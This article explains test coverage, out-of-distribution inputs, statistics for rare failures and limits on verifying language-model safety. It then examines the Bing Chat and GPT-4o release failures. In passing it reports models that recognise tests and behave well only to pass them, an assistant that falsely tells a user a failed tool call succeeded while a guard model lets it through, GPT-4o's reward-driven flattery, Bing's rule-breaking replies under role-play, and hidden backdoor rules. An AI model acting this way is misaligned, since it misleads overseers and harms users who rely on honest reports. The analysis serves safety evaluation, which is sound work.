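# Training-data coverage, rare input combinations and out-of-distribution testing of language-model products

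## What coverage means for a product that accepts free text

A language-model product is software, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, in which a large language model generates the replies. Most older software limits people to buttons, forms and menus, so its makers can list the possible inputs. The makers of a product that accepts free text cannot do this, because people can type anything, at any length and in any language. Some of what they type will be unlike anything the developer used in training or tested before release.

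Coverage is the share of a defined set of inputs, or of combinations of input features, that a training set or test set contains. Developers widen training coverage in the hope that the product will behave safely on unusual requests, and widen test coverage to find requests where it doesn't. How much they can widen either depends on what counts as an input.

### What the model reads

An input is everything the model reads before it answers, not just the user's latest message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, defines valid input as a conversation, meaning a list of messages that each have a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. Tool messages carry the output of programs the model has called, such as a web browser. The list also includes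 the assistant's earlier replies, and messages can contain images and audio as well as text.

Users may not know that system or developer messages exist, and developers may not know what system messages OpenAI has inserted. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, ChatGPT drops some of it, and the user may not know which parts the model still receives.

Two people can type the same words and give the model different inputs, because the input includes the earlier conversation. "Yes, go ahead" is harmless after an offer to suggest a recipe, but after an offer to delete a folder it authorises an action that may be impossible to undo. A test record that contains only the last message is therefore incomplete.

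### Counting inputs and grouping them

Models process text as tokens, units about the size of a word or a piece of a word. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a message 20 tokens long, roughly one sentence. Each of the 20 positions can hold any of the $10^5$ tokens, so the number of possible messages is

$$(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}.$$

At ten billion messages a day, a product would receive fewer than $10^{15}$ messages in a century. These would cover less than $10^{-80}$ of all possible messages, and the fraction would be even smaller if the rest of the conversation counted as part of the input.

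Nearly all of those messages are gibberish that no one will ever send, so the number is less alarming than it looks, and coverage of literal strings is a useless measure. Coverage becomes meaningful once someone has decided which inputs belong together. A team might describe each conversation by its language (20 values), its topic (50), its length (5) and whether the model can use tools (2). That makes 10,000 combinations, which a team can test. Three more features with ten values each make it ten million, so testers turn to methods such as covering arrays, which are small sets of tests that include every combination of values for any few features at least once.

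Grouping inputs can hide failures, though, because one passed test marks the whole group as covered, whatever the model does with the other inputs in it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

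Even a single wording is hard to test fully, because products usually pick each token partly at random, so the same input can produce different replies. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always chose the likeliest next token, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 random replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. A test suite that runs each prompt once would have recorded most of the 313 requests as safe.

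### What developers train on, what they test and what users send

It is easy to run together three bodies of text that have different origins and may overlap very little.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text from many sources. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes this as a weighted mixture, $P_{\text{pre}} = \sum_j \alpha_j P_j$, where each $P_j$ is one source and $\alpha_j$ is its share. A broader mixture leaves fewer subjects entirely unfamiliar to the model. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves as an assistant, including when it answers, when it refuses and what it does when a tool breaks. A subject can fill thousands of pages of pre-training text and still have no post-training example of how an assistant should handle it.

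Developers mostly choose test prompts because they are difficult, severe or likely to provoke a failure, so the prompts are useful for finding failures but don't represent ordinary use well. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily a model can distinguish tests from real use. The researchers, working at OpenAI, had the company's GPT-5.2 model produce replies in both settings, then asked separate copies of it to sort the transcripts. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests for every kind of conventional test, compared with 5.38% for production traffic, which is real users' conversations with a released product. They seem to have recognised most of the tests from obvious cues of format, such as exam-style questions. A model under test that picks up the same cues may behave differently than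 it will with customers.

The prompts users send keep changing. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They compared sets of prompts using MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two bodies of text from 0 (far apart) to 1 (alike). Randomly chosen sets scored 0.96 on average. Earlier prompts scored 0.54 against later ones, and prompts from different places scored only 0.05, even though the study was limited to English.

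They then fine-tuned three small open models on one slice of the prompts and compared each with a model trained on the slice being tested. GPT-4o judged which answer was better. Models trained on out-of-date prompts lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on prompts from the wrong user group or the wrong place lost about 88% and won 1% or 2%.

The drift over time measured larger than the gap between user groups (0.54 against 0.61), yet it reduced performance only half as much, possibly because the competing model in the time comparison had also trained on the earlier months. Some training sets held only 5,000 prompts, so a large commercial model may well be less fragile. The judge scored the quality of answers, not their safety. But a larger model would not stop what users ask from changing over time.

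### Out-of-distribution relative to what

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data in some reference set, which could be the pre-training data, the post-training data, the test suite or past traffic. The term means little unless you specify which set.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models, which are separate classifiers that score a conversation as safe or unsafe, on a deliberately restricted set of conversations. Whenever an assistant in that set called an outside program, the call worked. In one of the tests, a call to add groceries to a to-do list fails, and the assistant tells the user that it succeeded. This conversation is not unusual relative to pre-training text, which is full of software errors and of people lying about them, but it is out-of-distribution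 (OOD) relative to the post-training set. In the case that Feng and colleagues illustrate, the guard model passes it as safe because every call in its training examples was safe. They argue that the comparison with post-training data is the one that matters, since models acquire most of their safety behaviour in post-training.

Out-of-distribution inputs can be harmless. The same benchmark includes harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, which are far from the restricted training set.

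Finding text that is OOD for pre-training is much harder, because models train on so much text that it is difficult to know what is missing from it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using a toy model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote with practically no spelling mistakes. Typos are therefore OOD for this model, although they are very common in input to commercial chatbots.

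A model can fail on input whose wording is ordinary. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a model can do well on a benchmark that resembles its pre-training data and still fail when the goal or the form of the interaction changes.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

Let $D(x)$ be the share of expected traffic that consists of input $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model fails on it. The average failure rate is

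$$\sum_x D(x)\,f(x),$$

and the worst case is the largest value of $f(x)$ over all inputs, however seldom anyone sends them. Engineers who assess the reliability of software have long worked with the average. They call $D$ the operational profile, meaning a description of how people will use the system, and *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) carries the idea over to neural networks.

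Worst-case and average failure rates can be very far apart. Suppose a model fails every time on one odd kind of request, which makes up one conversation in a hundred million, and never fails otherwise. Its worst-case failure rate is 1, the highest possible, while its average failure rate is $10^{-8}$. Ordinary training optimizes the average, so it can leave a model prone to failure on a small set of rare inputs, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes.

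Wu and Hilton (2024) warn in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that rare inputs can become much more common when traffic changes, especially when someone causes the change deliberately with a jailbreak, a prompt built to get past a model's safeguards. If the odd request in the example became a popular trick and appeared in one conversation in ten thousand, the average failure rate would rise ten-thousandfold with no change to the model.

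*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the average probability of failure. In a product with a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day. A failure rate is hard to use without a definition of failure, and the paper recalculates its figures under three: harmful replies only, harmful replies plus any failure to refuse, and both of those plus gibberish.

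### What a clean test run shows

Suppose a developer runs $n$ tests and sees no failures. If each test fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works for samples larger than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

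If one million trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is three per million. If the product then handles one billion conversations, the test result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 3,000 failures. The true number may well be zero, but the test can't show where in that range it lies. Wu and Hilton observe that when random sampling finds no failures, it can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

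If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, one million trials would miss it about nine times in ten, but a billion conversations would contain about a hundred cases. To lower the bound to one failure per billion conversations, the developer would need three billion trials without a failure, three times the number of conversations. Any method that uses fewer trials has to extrapolate from failures that are easier to observe.

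Real audits have higher detection limits than $3/n$. After releasing its GPT-5.4 model, OpenAI searched about 700,000 sampled items of ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. The rule of three would suggest a bound of about 0.0004%, but Williams and colleagues calculated a detection threshold of 0.00286%, nearly seven times higher. They assumed that the audit would reliably detect a new type of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they split the 5% allowance for error among as many as ten new types. A kind of misbehaviour could therefore occur some 28,000 times in a billion items and still fall below that threshold.

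The arithmetic also assumes that the judge, the person or model that decides whether a reply is a failure, catches every failure. If the judge catches only half, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

Free-text test prompts can easily fail to be independent. A developer can produce a million of them by filling in 1,000 templates with different names and places. If the product handles all the versions of a template alike, the developer has effectively run only 1,000 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is three in a thousand, or three million failures in a billion conversations.

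The assumption that fails most often is that the tests represent real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that a statistical test of software is valid only if each case is as likely to appear in the test as in operation. Prompts that a developer picked for their difficulty do not meet this condition. Passing every hard prompt is encouraging, perhaps more so than passing every easy one, but nobody can calculate the product's failure rate from that result without knowing how the hard and easy prompts are related.

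A sample of real traffic meets the condition better, until the traffic changes. The causes Williams and colleagues list include new applications, world events, new tools and the seasons. The model's own behaviour also changes the traffic, because users learn what works and adapt their prompts. People also give a more capable model tasks that nobody gave its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks and released to a limited number of the company's staff. It failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures before restoring access for some of the staff.

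## The argument that finite examples cannot settle untested inputs

A clean test run limits the failure rate only on inputs like those in the test. Some critics go further and argue that no amount of testing can tell a developer how a model will behave on inputs nobody has tried. The philosopher Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in Scientific American, makes this case about alignment, the effort to fit an AI system's behaviour to human values. The same reasoning applies to any property a developer might test. In outline:

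1. People can put a language model in an unlimited number of situations, because they can type anything they can think of.
2. Researchers can observe the model in only a finite number of them. Some of the most important, such as an AI that really controls critical infrastructure, are too dangerous to try.
3. Whatever the researchers observe, infinitely many functions (rules that link inputs to replies) fit all of it and disagree elsewhere.
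4. Tests therefore can't show which function the model has learned, so nobody can reliably predict what it will do in a new situation.

To illustrate the third premise, Arvan compares "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie after that. Data collected before that date fit both rules. The date has passed, but the argument works with any future date.

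Arvan slightly overstates the first premise by calling the number of possible prompts uncountable. The number is finite for a model that can read only a fixed amount of text. This makes little difference to the argument, because even one-sentence prompts are far too numerous to test exhaustively.

The third premise is an old puzzle in philosophy. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts how Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some time $t$ or blue after it. Every green emerald found before $t$ fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green", yet everyone expects the next emerald to be green. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because they are used to it. The puzzle applies equally to predictions about bridges and gravity, so it can't be what makes language models especially unpredictable.

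These premises imply that tests give no logical guarantee about untested inputs. People also conclude that tests give no evidence at all about those inputs, or that behaviour on them is arbitrary, but neither conclusion follows.

### Tests give no guarantee

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves that for any finite set of tests there is a model that passes them all and fails catastrophically on some other input. The proof takes a model that behaves safely on every test and adds a hidden rule that makes it behave unsafely on one untested input. This works whenever at least one input remains untested, which is always the case for a product that accepts free text.

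The theorem establishes only that such a model could exist, but ordinary training does produce models that agree on the usual tests and differ elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) stress-tested models that had performed equally well on held-out data, meaning examples set aside from the training data. Two of the models predicted kidney injury from hospital records and differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the starting point of training. The stress tests changed some of each model's decisions, but not the same ones in both. A model's performance on one stress test was also often a poor predictor of its performance on another, so a developer can't identify the most robust model with a single extra test.

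### Tests do give evidence

Bayes' rule makes it possible to separate what tests settle from what they leave open. Let $f$ be a function the model might have learned and $S$ the test results. Then

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}.$$

If the model always gives the same reply to the same input, $P(S \mid f)$ is 1 when $f$ fits every result and 0 otherwise. The tests rule out every function that disagrees with even one result and leave the relative odds of the others unchanged.

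Suppose a model might be honest, might lie about medicine, or might lie only after a certain date. A thousand truthful answers to varied medical questions make it very unlikely that the model lies about medicine, but they don't help distinguish an honest model from one that will lie after the date. Arvan is therefore right about the date, but the developer has still learned something about how the model answers medical questions.

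If the tests are a random sample of real use and none fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the average failure rate, whichever function the model has learned. It can't bound the failure rate under a condition that never occurs in the sample, such as a future date or real control of a power grid.

The condition of this kind that is hardest to rule out is being tested, because it holds in every test and almost never in ordinary use. In *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, MIRI, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which models recognised tests and behaved well to pass them. The rule "behave well when someone is testing you" is much less contrived than one that depends on a date, and it fits every clean test result. Running more tests that the model can recognise won't rule it out, but tests that the model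 can't tell from real use might.

### Untested behaviour is not arbitrary

In the academic paper behind the article, Arvan goes further and concludes that a model is always far more likely to be misaligned than aligned, because misaligned functions vastly outnumber aligned ones. Yao makes a similar count. If only one yes-or-no function of $m$ bits is safe, it is one of $2^{2^m}$ possible functions, or about one in $10^{308}$ for ten bits.

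These arguments work only if training picks more or less at random among the functions that fit the data. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, point out that the same assumption would make all machine learning impossible. They give the example of a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and the number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those functions do very badly on the remaining problems, but the network generalised to problems it hadn't seen.

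Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested the idea on a problem small enough to analyse fully. Their networks took seven bits as input and gave a yes-or-no answer, so there were only 128 possible inputs. They trained the networks on 64 of these until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, and one of these chosen at random does no better than chance on the other half. The trained networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

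The reason is a bias towards simple functions. Let $K$ be the complexity of a function, roughly the length in bits of its shortest description. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$, but the chance that a network with random parameters computes any particular one of them shrinks at about the same rate:

$$\underbrace{2^{K}}_{\text{number of functions}} \times \underbrace{2^{-K}}_{\text{chance of each}} \approx 1.$$

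Complex functions far outnumber simple ones, but that no longer gives them an overall advantage. When Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions by starting training from larger random parameters, the networks still perfectly fit the half of the data used for training but did much worse on the other half.

Real networks can also learn the bad functions. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fail on unseen data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training set but scored below 53% on the test set, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks had parameters close to the ones it found. So Arvan's third premise is true of real networks, but among the functions that fit the training data, training tends to find those based on patterns that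 many examples share. These patterns carry over to new inputs, while a stored table of cases would not.

It is less clear how much this helps with safety. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) notes that a preference for simple functions helps only if the right answer is simple in the same sense. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* says that a simple solution to a hard problem often depends on superficial features that work in the training data but fail in deployment. Simplicity does count against Arvan's example, since "tell the truth" is shorter than the same rule with a date attached. But "say what the person grading you will approve of" is also short, and it fits the training data just as well wherever the graders make no mistakes.

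Critics of Belrose and Pope add that it was reasonable to worry about networks failing to generalise until researchers found methods that worked, and that nobody has yet shown that a method works for honesty. That seems right to the extent that the evidence above comes from tasks with known answers and from new inputs of the same kind as the old ones.

### Proof instead of testing

Chip designers can't test every input either. A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has to handle $2^{128}$ pairs, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. A million copies of the circuit, each testing a billion pairs a second, would need about $10^{16}$ years to test them all. If reliability required testing every input, nobody could build a reliable divider, yet people trust computers to divide. Some commenters in online forums have made this point in reply to Arvan's argument.

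Engineers manage it because they know how the circuit should work. It contains 64 sub-circuits, one for each bit of the answer, and anyone who understands the arithmetic can predict how each should differ from its neighbour. Mistakes still get through. In 1994 a fault in the floating-point division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor, known as the FDIV bug, led to a recall that cost the company about $475 million. Intel then turned to formal verification, mathematically proving that a design meets its specification for every input.

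The example shows that a system can be reliable without exhaustive testing. It doesn't show that testing is enough, since Intel adopted proof after its tests had missed the bug. And proof requires an exact specification. For whole numbers, a divider given $a$ and $b$ must return $q$ and $r$ such that

$$a = bq + r, \qquad 0 \le r < b.$$

That one line determines the right answer for every pair in which $b$ is greater than zero. Nobody can write such a line for "safe reply". Instructions for opening a lock without a key are useful to someone locked out of their own house and harmful if given to a burglar, and the two may type exactly the same words. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues from information theory that no specification can be complete if something outside it determines what counts as harm. Even if the full argument is wrong, developers don't have a complete specification now.

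A divider also has parts that people designed for known purposes, whereas training sets a language model's billions of parameters without anyone deciding what each one does. A developer may still be able to prove things about the ordinary software around the model, for example that a shopping assistant can't send a payment until the customer presses a button. That proof would hold whatever the model wrote, but it wouldn't rule out bad advice about what to buy.

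### What the impossibility results prove

Even with an exact definition of a safe reply, checking a model against it might take too long. Yao proves that the check is coNP-complete. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving coNP-complete problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof starts with a logical formula that has $m$ true-or-false variables. Yao constructs a model that takes values for these variables as input and replies safely if they make the formula true and unsafely if they make it false. The model is safe on all $2^m$ inputs only if the formula is true for every input. Deciding whether a formula has that property is a standard coNP-complete problem, which a fast safety checker would also solve quickly.

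Yao states the result for systems with expressiveness $\mathsf{EXP}(m)$, meaning that they can reproduce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on any $m$ inputs. The proof instead requires a system that can compute a formula over $m$ bits, which neural networks can also do.

The result covers only tolerated error rates below $2^{-m}$, because a single bad input among $2^m$ produces an error rate of exactly $2^{-m}$. This threshold falls as the system becomes more expressive, from about one in a million when $m$ is 20 to just under one in a billion when $m$ is 30 and about $10^{-30}$ when $m$ is 100. Yao therefore gets the direction wrong in arguing that a tolerance of one failure in a billion falls in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. The failure-free random trials that the rule of three requires for one in a billion are expensive, but they wouldn't take longer than the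 age of the universe.

Yao also counts a model as safe only if it is safe on every possible input, arguing that capable AI systems will seek out edge cases. That is a good reason to care about the worst input. But coNP-completeness only makes it very unlikely that a fast checker could work on every model. It leaves open whether someone could check one particular model, or one built to be easy to check.

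Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no checker can be sound, complete and tractable over an unrestricted set of inputs, though any two of these are possible. A checker is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model. Part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide every case of a non-trivial question about what other programs do. Agarwal acknowledges that this part doesn't apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. For these models, the obstacle is the amount of computation.

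Agarwal illustrates the limits of testing with a model that reads a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a hidden threshold. The model counts as aligned if its threshold is at most a cut-off of 0.05. Models with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 agree on every input outside that range, so tests there can't tell them apart. But a tester who knows the cut-off can run one test at exactly 0.05 and correctly classify every model except one whose threshold is precisely 0.05. To get more unavoidable mistakes, Agarwal lets an opponent move the cut-off after the tester has chosen the tests. A single test can be more informative than a million blind ones if the tester knows the model's structure and has an exact specification, but testers of language models have neither.

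Vassilev (2025), of the US standards agency NIST, concludes in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that some harmful prompts will get past any guardrail (a filter or rule that blocks unacceptable prompts). The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

The theorem doesn't support that conclusion. The unprovable statement in the proof is that every program that outputs a certain harmful prompt is longer than some number $n$. This statement is about how far the prompt can be compressed, and a filter can block the prompt without proving it. A filter that blocks everything lets no harmful prompt through, although the product would be useless. Vassilev's version for finite context windows relies on the same statement and has the same gap. The paper's advice to keep looking for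 new attacks and updating the rules is sensible with or without the theorem. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) instead look for the limits of filters in the computation that filtering requires.

It is still possible to guarantee a network's behavior over a limited region of inputs, but such guarantees are hard to extend to larger regions. Agarwal trained a tiny network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to give an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, then applied interval bound propagation, a method that passes whole ranges of inputs through the network and calculates a value the output can't fall below. The method certified areas of up to 49% of the region, but was inconclusive at 64% and above. For the whole region, it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. The network was 95% accurate on a grid of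 test points, so its output may have fallen below 0.5 somewhere in the region, in which case certifying the whole region would have been wrong.

A commercial language model has billions of parameters and no rule as precise as "at least 0.5". Agarwal considers all current alignment evaluations to be statistical assurance, which accepts some chance of approving an unsafe system. These evaluations include benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). A developer who wanted a proof instead would have to limit it to a defined set of inputs, and Agarwal expects that ensuring that this set matches what users send would be harder than the proof.

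## Two releases whose tests missed the failure: Bing Chat and GPT-4o

Developers who can't prove that a product is safe have to rely on tests, but users sometimes find within days failures that months of testing missed. Microsoft and OpenAI have each published an account of such a failure. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat insulted some users and was still declaring its love for one user two hours into a conversation. Microsoft's testers seem to have had few very long conversations with it. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, made it flatter people and encourage their impulsive decisions. OpenAI had not measured flattery in its tests before releasing the update.

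### Bing Chat and long conversations

Bing Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, ran on GPT-4 before OpenAI had released that model to the public. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of the company's safety work last updated that April, describes several kinds of testing. Starting in late summer 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4 with no added safeguards. A team of experts then ran many rounds of red-teaming on the Bing features, and other testers looked for weaknesses without attacking the system.

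Microsoft also automated part of the work. Its experts wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, and a second chatbot played the user and talked to Bing. GPT-4 labelled the resulting conversations, following guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely agreed with human ones. Microsoft calls this an updated method, so some of it may date from after the launch. The company doesn't say how long the simulated conversations were.

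The launch on February 7 was a limited preview, open to selected people in more than 169 countries. A week later, in a post called *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft reported that 71% of users had given the AI answers a thumbs up. The problems arose in sessions of 15 or more questions, where Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. Microsoft suggested two causes: a very long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and the model sometimes copies the user's tone. A few people had chatted for two hours, and some were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which Microsoft said it hadn't fully envisioned.

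*Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (Willison, 2023) quotes a more specific explanation from Mikhail Parakhin, a senior Microsoft executive. He said that when users wrote very rude or strange statements and kept going for several turns, the model lost track of who had said what and began predicting the user's next message instead of its own reply. He called this a line of attack "we missed initially". The cause does not have to be any single message in such a conversation.

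*A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), published in the New York Times with a transcript, describes the best-known example, a two-hour conversation. In reply to Roose's seventh message, the chatbot wrote that it didn't wish to change any of its rules. Roose later brought up the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people repress, and in his sixteenth message asked the chatbot to answer as that self and be as unfiltered as possible. The reply included "I want to break my rules". After about an hour the chatbot declared its love for Roose, and it returned to the subject even after helping him with a question about buying a rake.

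The sixteenth message came within the first hour and asked for roughly the kind of answer it got, so the length of the conversation may have had little effect on that reply. A tester could check by sending the same message at the start of a new conversation and comparing the replies. Roose hadn't asked for the declaration of love, but it followed an hour of probing personal questions, so the transcript doesn't show how much was due to the conversation's length and how much to its subject.

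Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the vast majority of users' conversations in testing were shorter and more focused, and that the length and range of Roose's might have contributed to the odd replies. He added that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab", which seems too strong, because a tester could have typed for two hours just as Roose did. More likely, nobody thought this kind of use important enough to test. Yusuf Mehdi, another Microsoft executive, says in *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023), an NPR story carried by WHYY, that the company hadn't expected people to have hours-long conversations that turned personal.

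Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It announced the limits in a second post, titled *The new Bing & Edge*. After five turns the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier messages from the model's input. Most people found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But 1% of a million conversations is 10,000, so very long conversations could be a small share of the total and still be numerous.

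Microsoft had raised the daily limit to 100 by February 24, as Willison notes, and it later allowed 30 turns in a conversation. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Parakhin wrote in September 2023 that nobody reached 30.

There is also evidence that an earlier test had turned up the hostile behaviour. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, reports that a user in India, where Microsoft was testing a chatbot in 2022, posted on a company forum that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed". The customer service representative who answered didn't understand the post. Parakhin at first said there had been no such negative feedback, then acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases.

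Microsoft says its tests in India began with earlier models, and one complaint isn't enough to establish how often the problem occurred. Still, the complaint weakens the claim that only a wider release could have revealed it. Microsoft may have needed someone to read the complaints as much as it needed longer tests.

### GPT-4o and flattery

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a GPT-4o update that made the model more sycophantic passed the company's review. The updated model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

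OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Staff watched early use, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback.

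Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts, and the update generally looked good, including on tests of behaviour. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on real people, and they seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

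Experts inside the company also talked to the model, and some thought it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI released the update despite these subjective impressions because the evaluations and the A/B test had shown good results, and it later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec already discouraged it. Researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but OpenAI hadn't added their work to the release process. As a result, no release test scored the model for sycophancy.

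The A/B test could easily have rewarded sycophancy. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of ratings to training as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If people give a thumbs up to replies that flatter them, a model trained on those ratings learns to flatter, and then does well in a trial that counts the ratings. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it still would not have shown whether the advice was good.

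OpenAI had also tested many of the changes individually, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem only in combination.

### Uncovered inputs and unmeasured behaviour

A test can miss a failure because none of its inputs trigger it, or because the model fails during the test and no judge counts the reply as a failure. Bing Chat's tests missed its failure mainly for the first reason, and GPT-4o's mainly for the second. Estimating a failure rate from a clean test run requires a different calculation for each.

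Suppose a share $w$ of real conversations are very long, and a developer runs $n$ tests, all short. If the tests represent short conversations fairly and none fails, the rule of three limits the failure rate in short conversations to about $3/n$. The tests place no limit on long ones, which might fail every time. The upper bound on the average failure rate is then roughly

$$(1-w)\,\frac{3}{n} + w.$$

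If $w$ is 1%, Microsoft's figure for conversations of 50 or more messages, the bound never falls below 1%, even after a billion short tests. But 300 long conversations without a failure, if they were a fair sample of long use, would put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate among long conversations. This would reduce the contribution of long conversations to the overall bound from 1% to 0.01%.

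More varied prompts could therefore have helped Microsoft, provided that the testers also varied the length of the conversations. A million different opening questions, each in a new conversation, would still leave long conversations untested. The testers would also have needed to vary their tone, because the people who got the strangest replies had often been provoking the model.

For flattery, the relevant number is the judge's recall, $r$, meaning the share of failures that the judge catches. A clean run gives an upper bound of about

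$$\frac{3}{rn}.$$

When no one is scoring sycophancy, $r$ is zero, and there is no bound no matter how many prompts are added, because extra prompts increase only $n$. OpenAI's tests had probably already produced many flattering replies, since users ran into them within days. A judge told to look for flattery might have found them in the existing transcripts. Rereading transcripts would not have been enough for Bing, because short conversations could not have revealed what the model did after two hours.

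Both companies' tests may have had gaps in the inputs they covered as well as in the failures they scored. Microsoft says it measured harms including jailbreaks, harmful content and statements that search results didn't support. Insults would presumably count as harmful content, but a declaration of love might not, so longer simulations might have produced one and still recorded a pass. OpenAI admitted that its offline evaluations weren't broad or deep enough, and that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A wider choice of prompts about personal decisions might have made the flattery more obvious to the experts who read the replies, but it wouldn't have given the automated tests a way to score it.

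### Changes to the release tests

By April 2023, Microsoft had red-teamers from different regions continuously attacking the released Bing, and staff used their findings to expand the data for improving the system. The company also committed to updating its measurements whenever the product changed and adding test cases as new problems appeared. Its specific remedy for very long sessions was still the limit on turns, and it said it had learned of the problem during the preview.

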